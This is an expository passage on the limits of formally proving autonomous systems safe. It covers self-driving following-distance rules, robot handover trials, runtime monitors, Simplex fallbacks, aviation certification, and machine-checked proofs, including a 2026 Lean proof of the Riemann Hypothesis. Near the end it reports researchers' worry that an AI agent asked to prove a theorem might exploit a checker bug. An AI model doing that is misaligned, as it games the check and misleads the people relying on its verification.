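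One proposal is to divide the conditions in which a car may drive into many small sets, such as "dry, flat motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour". Engineers can prove a safe distance for each set, and the car switches between sets as conditions change. In near-freezing weather, for example, it might assume ice before it reaches a bridge. This separates what engineers can prove from what they have to estimate, but doesn't remove the uncertainty. If the car mistakes an icy bridge for a dry road, it will follow a rule correctly proved for dry roads.

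No reasonable choice of figures covers every event. A boulder can fall onto the road and stop the front car faster than any brakes could. Another car can cut in, or the front car can swerve and reveal a stopped car just ahead.

### Choosing the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already conceded much of this in their original paper. If the front car brakes harder than assumed, they write, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident". But if the rule assumes no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car has to treat it as standing still, and the distance in the example grows from 111 to 168 metres. They say this would make normal traffic impossible. They argue that human drivers also make assumptions about one another, so regulators should set reasonable values, with different ones for rain, ice and snow. If every road user kept to these assumptions and responded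 properly to danger, there would be no accidents. In a discussion of *Proveably safe self driving cars*, an online essay that defends this approach, one participant preferred the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions".

This is a good answer to anyone who accuses them of hiding the assumptions. Regulators can dispute a published braking rate more easily than a following distance that a neural network has learned. But publishing the assumptions does not protect passengers whose car runs into a vehicle stopped by a boulder, even if nobody is to blame.

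The engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on these assumptions, in April 2022. Weast had chaired the working group for more than two years, according to a status report from IEEE (2022). For several common traffic situations, the standard lists what a safety model has to assume about other road users. For a car driving behind another vehicle, the only item listed is a maximum for the braking of the vehicle in front, which is b_f in the formula above. An IEEE overview gives the symbol but no value. The assumptions should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the overview defines as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

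People still have to choose the values that a proof assumes. The overview cites a German regulation that allows a self-driving system to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using this figure instead of 8 m/s² increases the safe distance in the example from 111 to 123 metres. The studies that the working group reviewed give maximum pedestrian speeds from 1.8 m/s, for people walking in a laboratory, to 12.4 m/s, for someone running across a junction. The higher figure is about the top speed of an Olympic sprinter, and a car that allowed for it would have to drive very slowly past every pavement. IEEE (2024) has since published guidance on how to find and validate such values.

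The standard covers assumptions about other road users, so it does not cover the car's own braking figure, which changed from 4 to 3 m/s² in the example. It does not cover perception errors either, and IEEE says that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### Where models go wrong

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officials who assessed the alarm did not believe it, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader was in New York. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, uses the incident to show what can happen when a model leaves something out. A proof would probably not have helped, because the designers would have left the moon out of the specification too. Smith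 also gives the everyday example of traffic lights that detect waiting vehicles by their metal. Bicycles contain too little metal to set off the detector, so the designers' model of traffic does not fit them.

A model can also contain the right quantities with the wrong values. A proof that leaves the values as symbols, like the one for RSS, doesn't help engineers choose them. Some values change too quickly to set in advance. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows pipes through currents its designers can't fully predict. To allow for this, they recalculate its set of reachable states while it is moving.

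Sensors add errors of their own. The RSS formula treats the distance and both speeds as known. If a sensor overestimates the distance by 5 per cent, a car that appears to be 111.4 metres behind is only 106.1 metres behind, which is too close. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but Koopman and colleagues point out that a run of very bad readings is always possible. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes one approach, in which researchers prove that the vehicle is safe as long as a neural network's errors stay within a stated limit, which they call a perception contract. They then use statistics to estimate how reliably the network stays within that limit.

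People are even harder to model than sensors. The theorem about aircraft collision avoidance assumed that the other pilot flies straight ahead, and RSS assumes that nobody reverses without warning in front of a moving car. The people who operate a system can also make it fail. Smith recounts how an operator loaded a training tape with a simulated Soviet attack onto a spare computer, which then took over when the main warning computer failed. He argues that because so little can be proved about people, designers tend to specify only what happens inside the machine. They may then prove that a signal line rises by three volts, when what matters is that the system launches a missile only if an attack is real.

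Finally, a model that was accurate when the proof was done may not stay accurate. Brakes wear out, owners buy different tyres, and programmers add code, as they did with Remote Agent. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car could test its brakes from time to time. When the software changes, a proof has an advantage over test drives. If Mobileye rewrites its planning program, it has to show that the new program still keeps the distance, but it doesn't have to prove the distance formula again, because RSS does not depend on how the planner works.

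### Smith's argument and the engineer's reply

Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox and Stanford, wrote his paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war. He asked whether people could feel safer if the programs that control nuclear weapons were proved correct, and concluded that they could not. Computers act on the world through a model, so both the relation between program and model and the relation between model and world have to be right. Logicians have a precise theory of the first, but nobody has one for the second, where Smith thought systems so often fail.

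A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification. People write both in terms of the same model, so if the model is wrong, the two can agree and both be wrong. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". Nancy Leveson has since written, in a column that egdaylight compares with Smith's paper, that formal verification can show only the consistency of two formal models.

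Smith argues that a larger model does not solve the problem, because a model is useful only if it leaves things out. He imagines a refrigerator contract that specifies temperature, volume, power use and price. A cold plastic bag might meet these requirements, and so might a refrigerator that flings objects across the kitchen when someone opens the door. The buyer can add clauses about both, but can never list everything she takes for granted. The model also has to include how people use the refrigerator, since a refrigerator with a running toaster inside will fail to meet the temperature requirement without being defective.

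Like a proof about an autonomous system, every engineering calculation depends on assumptions that may be wrong. A structural engineer who calculates that a bridge will hold 40 tonnes assumes the strength of the steel and the weight of the lorries. If the steel is bad, the bridge may collapse, but that doesn't make the calculation worthless. Engineers also test the steel, inspect the bridge and post a weight limit. Similarly, a software engineer can test the model and use a runtime monitor to check some of its assumptions while the system runs.

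Smith accepts much of this. He says proofs are very useful because constructing them forces people to make their model explicit and often uncovers bugs. He also says people reason with incomplete models just as machines do, so giving a person a few seconds to decide on a nuclear strike would be no safer. He suggests looking for ways to slow the weapons down. His argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on a proof alone or overstate what it shows, but it is not a reason to do without one.

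The comparison with bridges is less reassuring in some ways. An engineer who is unsure of the steel can use a thicker beam, and a car whose brakes may be weak can stay 157 metres behind instead of 111. Remote Agent had no such margin. It stopped if an event arrived between two particular instructions, and making the rest of the program more robust would not have prevented that. Exhaustive checking is especially valuable for errors of this kind, and leaving part of the program out of the model is especially risky.

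Bridge builders can also draw on long experience with similar bridges. Smith notes that people usually trust a program because it has worked where they use it, and he worried that the missile defences planned in the 1980s could never be tested in real use. Cars can be tested on the road, but a car with the wrong braking figure may drive for years without trouble until the car in front brakes as hard as it can.

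## Combining proof with testing, simulation and monitoring

Test drives would eventually expose a wrong braking figure, but rarer failures require longer drives. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how long the drives would have to be for fatal failures.

### How far a car has to drive

In 2013 road crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Suppose a self-driving car causes deaths at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for a small λ is almost exactly e^(−λn). If this chance is 5 per cent or less and the car does complete the distance without a death, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below λ. For a confidence level C, the distance they need is given by

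e^(−λn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C)/λ

With C = 0.95 and the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, n is 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. This would show only that the cars are no deadlier than the average driver. Showing that they are ten times safer would take ten times the distance. A single death during the test would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years, to measure a rate near the human one to within 20 per cent.

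More frequent events need much less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and at that rate the same formula gives a distance of less than 4 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could demonstrate a low death rate in this way before putting its cars on sale. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. But the formula applies only to miles without a death, and it assumes λ stays the same, whereas Waymo has changed its software and added cities. Its figures are more informative about injuries. Waymo says its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. This is the company's own analysis, and Waymo had to start carrying passengers before it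 could collect the data.

The calculation also assumes that nobody knew anything about the car before its first mile. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one contributor calls this unrealistic, because nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions. He and his colleagues ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. Suppose the engineers are 90 per cent sure that a car will never cause a death, and think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is as dangerous as a human driver. By Bayes' rule, about 69 million miles without a death would make them 95 per cent sure. A proof could supply part of the initial 90 per cent. If the proof assumed the wrong braking rate, however, the engineers would have no justification for driving 200 million fewer miles.

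A proof can cover events that happen once in a billion miles, but engineers need measurements to support its assumptions. They don't have to drive 275 million miles to find out how well a car brakes on a wet road, because they can measure it on a test track in a few days. Proof can therefore replace one question that is very expensive to test with several cheaper ones about brakes, sensors and people. (How often a brake fails without warning may still be an expensive question.)

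### A robot that hands over a table leg

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, used a model checker, a simulator and physical trials on the same task, and treated each disagreement between the results as a sign that something needed correcting. Their robot, BERT 2, helps a person assemble a table. It picks up a leg, holds it out and uses its sensors to check whether the person is looking the right way, has a hand in the right place and is pulling on the leg. It lets go only if all three checks pass. The strictest target required at least 95 per cent of handovers to succeed, and a weaker one, for research use, required 60 per cent.

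The probabilistic model checker PRISM gave a success rate of 99.9995 per cent. In the model, the person always did the right thing and the robot could read its sensors repeatedly, so a handover failed only if the robot ran out of time. The simulator, which ran the robot's real control software, produced 80 successes in 100 attempts. The simulated robot kept dropping the leg, which the model did not allow for. When the researchers had the physical robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times, it dropped it three times, so the model was wrong to leave out drops, but the simulator produced far too many.

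After practising, ten volunteers then tried the handover ten times each, and 88 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The robot dropped the leg twice, failed to notice the person's pull seven times and misjudged the position of the hand three times. The researchers adjusted the simulator, partly by trial and error, to produce failures at about these rates. Of 500 new simulations, 87.8 per cent succeeded.

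Correcting the model took longer. When they entered the measured sensor errors, the model still gave almost 100 per cent, because the modelled robot could keep reading its sensors until it got the right result. The measured rates were for whole handovers, so they changed the model to allow one reading per handover, which gave 90.0 per cent. Adding dropped legs and a rare software crash lowered this to 88.0 per cent.

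The close agreement between 88.0, 87.8 and 88.0 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The model's final answer is almost exactly the product of the success rates that the researchers had put into it:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

Three of these four numbers came from the trials, so the model was almost bound to agree with them. The trials alone were also enough to reject the 95 per cent target. If the robot succeeded 95 per cent of the time and its attempts were independent, the chance of 12 or more failures in 100 attempts would be less than 1 in 200. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate, but argue that the agreement justifies more confidence in it. New trials, with the model and simulator unchanged, would have been a better test of that claim.

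The disagreements taught them more. In one of the 500 simulations, the control software crashed because it could not reach the module that plans the arm's movements, and nobody had written code to deal with this. The crash may happen only on a busy simulation computer, but 100 physical trials could easily miss a fault that occurs once in 500 runs. The methods also covered different requirements:

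| Requirement | Model | Simulation | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person is not ready, keep hold of the leg | 100% | 53 of 53 | situation never arose |
| If the person is ready, hand over the leg | 88.0% | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| Start at a restricted speed | not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Within 10 cm of the person, move the hand slowly | not modelled | situation never arose | 90 of 90 |

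The score of 446 out of 446 came from a mistranslated requirement. In the program that checked the simulations, "the person is ready" was translated as "the sensors report the person as ready". The program therefore could not detect wrong sensor readings, which caused all ten failures in the trials. The model's 100 per cent in the first row also depends on the untested assumption that the sensors never report an unready person as ready. The trials provided no data on this because the volunteers were ordered to complete every handover and obeyed.

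### Requirements that the hardware could not meet

A disagreement can also show that a requirement needs changing. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (2022), Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues studied the debris-catching robot arm whose 20 requirements they had written with NASA's tool FRET. The arm photographs a spent rocket motor with a depth camera, chooses a point on the rim of the nozzle, grips the motor there and pulls it closer. They used a program verifier called Dafny to prove properties of the software that chooses the point, for example that it picks the best-scoring candidate it has calculated. They could not use Dafny to prove how hard the gripper would squeeze, so they wrote monitors for that and several other requirements, and ran them on recordings from a simulator and from a laboratory testbed with two robot arms.

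One requirement was that the gripper apply a force of 180 newtons. The simulated gripper did, but 180 newtons was the real gripper's maximum and it could not always reach it, so the monitor reported a violation. The arm also had to pull the motor between 0.3 and 0.5 metres (the paper gives this range in metres in one place and in centimetres in another), but the real arm's safety mode stopped it sooner. The researchers relaxed the requirements to a force of 100 to 180 newtons and a distance of at least 0.2 metres, and the testbed then met both.

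Changing a requirement to fit the machine is reasonable only if the new version still meets people's needs. Farrell and colleagues say they determined the new force range by experiment. When they deliberately reduced the force to 40 newtons, the motor slipped out of the gripper, so the grip needs more than 40 newtons to hold. Whether 100 newtons is enough in orbit depends on how well the testbed imitates a weightless rocket motor. Another requirement was that the motor be motionless before contact. The researchers set it up that way in both the simulator and the laboratory, so they could not observe what happens if it is slowly turning. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still lists the step from simulation to hardware as an open problem for this project in 2026.

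### Searching for failures

The simulations of the table-leg robot mostly repeated the typical handover. Engineers who want to find failures can choose each simulation in the light of the previous ones. This is called falsification, and it requires a score that shows how close a run came to breaking a requirement. Signal temporal logic has one, known as robustness. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and engineers calculate it from the inside of the formula outwards:

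- The score of x ≥ c is x − c, and the score of x ≤ c is c − x.
- "Not" reverses the sign of a score.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- G[a,b] takes the smallest score between times a and b, and F[a,b] takes the largest.

Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a person for four seconds and must come practically to a halt at some point in that time:

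G[0,4] (distance ≥ 0.5) ∧ F[0,4] (speed ≤ 0.1)

A simulator records one value per second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Distance − 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Speed (m/s) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 − speed | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The smallest value in the distance row is 0.2 and the largest in the speed row is 0.1. "And" takes the smaller of the two, so the run satisfies the formula with a score of 0.1.

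A search program now varies something in the simulation, such as when the person steps out of a doorway, looking for the lowest score. Suppose the score is 0.08 if the person steps out after one second and 0.03 after 1.4 seconds. A tester who recorded only passes and failures would see two passes. Because the score fell, the program tries a later time, 1.8 seconds, and gets −0.02, which is a failure. Statistical model checking samples runs at random, without this guidance.

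The search can still go wrong. In the example, the robot could come nine centimetres closer to the person without changing the score, because the speed condition determines the score. Engineers often rescale the quantities to avoid this, though it is not obvious how many centimetres should count as much as a metre per second. The program may also settle on a near miss when a different part of the search space contains a crash. The score also helps little with faults like the deadlock in NASA's Remote Agent, which happened only if an event arrived between two particular instructions. An event that arrived just before that gap would have given the same score as one that arrived hours before it.

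Engineers can replay any failure the program finds, though it may come from a fault in the simulator, as most of the dropped table legs did. They learn rather little if the program finds no failure. Manganaris and colleagues classify falsification as a method that gives weaker guarantees than verification.

### Monitors

Runtime monitors check the system's actual runs, including those that no modeller or tester thought of. The monitors in the debris study give either a final verdict, "satisfied" or "violated", or a provisional one, "satisfied so far" or "not satisfied so far". A rule that something must never happen is "satisfied so far" until the thing happens or the run ends, and a rule that something must eventually happen is "not satisfied so far" until it does.

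When Farrell and colleagues reduced the gripper's force to 40 newtons, the monitors correctly reported violations of the force and pulling requirements. But the motor had already slipped from the gripper by then, and the monitors were reading a recording. The researchers say the same monitors could run live, but they had not yet given the robot a way to react to a warning. A monitor for "never hit anyone" can only report a collision after it has happened, so a useful monitor has to check something that goes wrong earlier, such as the robot's distance from people or its brakes.

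Monitors also depend on sensors. In the handover trials, the monitors for speed and distance used the robot's own measurements, and Webster and colleagues say that a real assessment should measure these independently. If a robot's sensors show a person a metre away when the distance is 20 centimetres, a monitor that uses the same reading will not detect a problem.

### Checking reality against the model

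ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, checks at each step that the real system still behaves as the proved model allows. Let x be the system's measured state at one moment and x⁺ its state at the next. ModelPlex derives from the model a formula in x and x⁺ that is true only if the model has a run from x to x⁺. The derivation is a proof, and the resulting formula is arithmetic that a robot's computer can evaluate many times a second. As long as every step passes the check, the proof about the model still applies to the real system.

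The robot that approached a wall at 2 metres per second can serve as an example. It makes a decision every tenth of a second, and its proof assumes that it brakes at 2 m/s² or more. For a braking step of t seconds, one of the conditions is

v⁺ ≤ v − 2t

as long as the robot is still moving. Now suppose that worn brakes manage only 1.5 m/s². At 1.31 metres from the wall, the proved rule allows the robot to accelerate for one more interval, which takes its speed to 2.1 metres per second. Then it brakes. A tenth of a second later its speed should be at most 1.9, but it is 1.95, and the monitor raises the alarm. By this time the robot is 0.90 metres from the wall and needs 1.27 to stop. It hits the wall at about one metre per second.

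The monitor detected the false assumption as soon as it could, but by then it was too late. Braking once earlier in the day would have helped, which is a good reason for cars to test their brakes from time to time, as Koopman and colleagues suggest. ModelPlex can give more warning about the robot's own decisions, because it can check a command against the model before the motors carry it out, but it can check the physics only after the fact.

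The check also covers only quantities in the model. If the model includes no people, a person can stand between the robot and the wall and every step can still pass the check.

### A simpler controller in reserve

A machine needs a safe fallback when a monitor raises an alarm. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an arrangement called Simplex to provide one. A complex, unverified controller normally operates the machine. When necessary, a switch hands control to a second controller that is simple enough to prove safe.

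The switch has to act while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. For the robot and the wall, the simple controller only brakes, and the proved formula for the required distance determines when it must take over. At 2 metres per second, the complex controller can issue any command until the robot is 1.31 metres from the wall. Even if it were a neural network with millions of parameters, the robot would still stop in time without anyone having to verify the network, because the proof depends only on the simple controller, the switch and the motion of the robot.

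*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a similar design for a robot that inspects nuclear facilities. A safety system runs alongside the robot's main controller, and the two have to be physically separate and independent. This protects against a single fault disabling both, a protection that a Simplex switch lacks if it runs on the same computer as the complex controller.

However, the simple controller would also fail if the brakes were worn, since its proof assumes that they work. The switch may rely on the same faulty camera as the complex controller. Many machines also have no simple action that is always safe. A warehouse robot can stop, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. A robot holding a rocket motor in orbit might do more harm by letting go than by holding on. Simplex also protects only the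 property that the engineers proved, so the switch would not intervene if the complex controller satisfied that property but never took the robot where it was supposed to go.

### What regulators accept

Aviation has the clearest rules for counting a proof as evidence. Developers of airliner software generally follow DO-178C, a standard that sets out what they have to show by reviews, analysis and tests. DO-333, a supplement that the standards body RTCA published in 2011, lets them use formal methods for some of this, including part of what they would otherwise show by testing. They have to write the model and the properties in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify that the method is sound (it never reports a property as true when it may be false), and state and justify every assumption of the analysis. They still have to run tests on the real computer to show that the software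 and hardware work together.

DO-333 is thus strict about the premises of a proof as well as its logic. But it concerns software that implements written requirements, and engineers can't trace the weights of a neural network to requirements one by one. To address this gap, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a study in 2023 of how formal methods could support the approval of machine learning, using a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. One use is to prove that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the output. In November 2025 EASA put its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in aviation out for consultation. The rules for learned software are therefore much newer and less settled than the established way for manufacturers to get credit for a proof about conventional software.

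Developers of other autonomous systems often combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a general claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case but leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer. As of 2026, Waymo says it uses the methods in its safety case to judge whether its driving system is ready, and uses its crash statistics to check that judgement afterwards. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes safety arguments for drones that inspect mines and for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes.

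In a safety case for the car with the worn brakes, the proof of the following distance would support one claim and measurements of the brakes would support another, so a reviewer could see that the first claim is of no use without the second. But the company that wants approval usually writes the safety case, mostly in English, and no program can check whether the argument is convincing. Webster and colleagues cite a proposal that developers add a separate argument for why their evidence deserves confidence. For the table-leg robot, the researchers would have to disclose in that argument that they had adjusted the model and the simulator to match the trials.

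Regulators in some industries remain hard to convince. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the nuclear industry makes only limited use of AI because developers struggle to show that it is safe for specific operations.

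## Trusting proofs that nobody can read

A regulator who accepts a proof as evidence seldom reads it. She can read the property and the assumptions, but the proof may consist of thousands of machine-generated steps, so she relies on the program that checked them. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a program's check is a good reason to believe the result. An extreme case arose in November 2026, when a man released a machine-checked proof of the best-known open problem in mathematics without having mastered all of the proof himself.

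### The objections of 1979 and 1988

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, taught it, simplified it and used the result elsewhere without running into trouble, rather than because somebody has derived it from axioms. This process tends to expose mistakes. A proof that a program is correct does not go through it. Nobody reads such a proof, because it is long and tedious and interests only the people who need the program.

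"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". He has no reason of his own to believe the result. The paper also raises the concern that engineers would remove safety margins from a system once it seemed proved. And since real programs change constantly, even a proof that somebody had read would soon be out of date.

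James Fetzer, a philosopher, raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it. A program running on a computer is a physical process, and only observation can settle what a physical process will do. A proof can show that the program gives the right answer on an abstract machine that obeys certain axioms, but whether a real processor obeys them is an empirical question. (Smith had made a related point about models three years earlier.)

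Fetzer's objection holds however many people read a proof, because the proof describes only an abstract machine. The 1979 objection is easier to answer, if something other than a reader can find the mistakes in the proof.

### A checker instead of readers

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq separate finding a proof from checking it. People, search programs and AI models can produce the proof in any way they like. A small core program, the kernel, then checks every step against a fixed list of rules. A much simplified proof about the warehouse robot with the warning light shows how little the kernel needs to know:

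| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the robot is crossing, its light was on one step ago | assumption |
| 2 | If the light was on one step ago, nobody has entered the aisle | assumption |
| 3 | The robot is crossing | assumption |
| 4 | The light was on one step ago | lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | Nobody has entered the aisle | lines 2 and 4 |

To check line 4, the kernel only compares symbols. Line 1 has the form "if X, then Y", line 3 is X, and line 4 is Y. It can check millions of lines this way. Line 2 is an assumption, so the kernel accepts it, even though it is false in any warehouse where people ignore the light. Lean's logic has more rules than this and its proofs look different, but its kernel does the same kind of checking.

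A proof's trusted base is the software, hardware and definitions that must be correct for its conclusion to hold. This includes the kernel but not the person or program that wrote the proof. Even a careless or dishonest author can do no harm if the kernel works properly and people have checked the statement and the assumptions. Certificates from model checkers rely on the same separation between producing a result and checking it. This separation also makes a machine-checked proof easier to trust than most of what AI models produce.

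Human readers are a weaker safeguard than the 1979 paper might suggest. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Long proofs can also exhaust their readers. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were "99% sure". Hales then led a project to have a computer check every step, which ran from January 2003 to August 2014.

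### What the Lean community checked

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function is either a negative even integer or a complex number with real part 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no written proof.

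A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. They followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted on 12 November for anyone who meets a proof "checked in Lean":

| Question | What people did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the one mathematicians mean? | Used a definition that experts had already vetted |
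| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result |
| Does it prove that statement? | Ran two programs that compare the theorem with the vetted definition |
| Does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Ran Lean's kernel and several independent checkers |

No program can answer the first question, but it was unusually easy to answer here because Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained the Riemann Hypothesis as a definition. In ordinary notation, it reads: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. (The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there and the statement excludes that point.) A mathematician can compare this statement with a textbook in a minute, though she also relies on Mathlib's definition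 of ζ.

The third question is whether the theorem says what its name suggests. The 17 million lines of code could have redefined a term in a way that made the statement trivial. To check, volunteers wrote a short file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is the same one. The code could also have assumed what it claimed to prove. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the axioms on which the theorem depends, which are only the three standard ones, such as the axiom of choice.

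Compiling the code cannot answer the fourth question on its own, because Lean source files can contain programs that run during compilation, and a malicious one might tamper with the outcome. The checkers therefore read an export, a file of nearly 62 gigabytes that lists the definitions and proof steps as data that does not run. Nanoda, an independent checker written in the programming language Rust, accepted the file after almost 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another checker, con-leche, took a little over three minutes on 64 threads.

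When Sutherland last updated his page on the evening of the release, Lean's kernel was still checking the export. Older versions of two other checkers could not check it because the proof contains a type of definition they do not support. A third checker reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 modules and accepted them after he raised the limit. None of these checkers rejected the proof, and the next day's joint statement includes Lean's kernel among those that had accepted it.

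Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat Sutherland's checks, because he published the files and the commands. It therefore matters little that he ran them with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, even though Claude may appear to be checking its own work. Many people also compiled the library independently, which partly answers Fetzer as well. A checker is a physical process too, and a faulty memory chip could make it accept a bad proof, but the same fault is unlikely to affect dozens of machines in the same way.

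Those two days involved plenty of social process. Experts had discussed the definition, volunteers repeated each other's work, and rival programmers supplied the checkers. But De Millo and his colleagues had expected people to give this kind of scrutiny to the proof itself, which nobody had read.

### How much people understand

Alpöge wrote that he was publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In a footnote quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he added that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that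 Fields Medalist James Maynard was delighted that somebody had solved the problem but noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

Mathematicians have since begun to study the proof. Alpöge admitted that much of his code was unnecessary, and on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released two shorter versions that prove the same theorems. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) puts the version meant to be readable at about 300,000 lines and the compact one at 76,000. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran checking tools on the compact version and found no errors. He is also writing an account of the proof for human readers, with help from several AI models. His draft of 22 November has 265 pages and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results.

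Rubinstein has also laid out the core of the argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. A central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by very high powers but limited in size. Arguments of this type rest on the simple fact that a whole number divisible by 1,000 and strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. Knowing this gives a reader a rough idea of the proof's strategy, which nobody had gained from the 17 million lines of accepted code.

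Two other written versions run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI models did much of the writing, and no independent person has reviewed either version in full. As of early December 2026, no journal had published a complete account. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution, and its president remarked that the rules date from before AI.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a second proof announced on the same day, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. One specialist had been reading it for months. About eight hours after a colleague posted it online, the colleague added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. The draft was unfinished, and the reported problems may be repairable. Still, by the end of that day mathematicians had more reason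 to believe the first proof, which nobody could read, than Masullo's readable draft.

### When the checkers are wrong

The newsletter *Understanding AI* concluded that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. This is right, assuming that the statement is correct and Lean's logic is consistent. But people have found bugs in checkers, including several in 2026.

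In July 2026 Lean and an older version of Nanoda both accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. If a bug lets someone prove both a statement A and its negation, they can "disprove" the conjecture without finding a number that fails. From A it follows that "A is true or the Collatz conjecture is false". The negation rules out the first option, which leaves "the Collatz conjecture is false". The same argument works against any statement, so one such bug is enough to undermine the checker's verdict on every untrusted proof.

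People working with Claude also found seven bugs in Rocq. For years, few serious bugs in proof assistants had come to light, but Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models have become very good at finding them. He wrote con-leche in response. Some of his colleagues also feared that an AI agent told to prove a theorem might find it easier to exploit a bug in the checker. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. The worry is still reasonable, because a checker designed to catch honest mistakes may do badly against a program that searches for its weak points. Attackers can similarly exploit rounding errors in neural-network verifiers.

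Running several checkers helps to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three checkers has a one in a thousand chance of accepting a particular bad proof. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three accept it is one in a billion. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects all of them, the chance is at least one in ten thousand, and adding a fourth checker with the same weakness would not bring it below that.

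Checkers can share a weakness in several ways:

- Programmers may copy a method from an existing checker along with its mistake, or make the same mistake in the same difficult place. Breitner singles out the bookkeeping for "nested inductive types", a way of defining data structures that contain collections of themselves.
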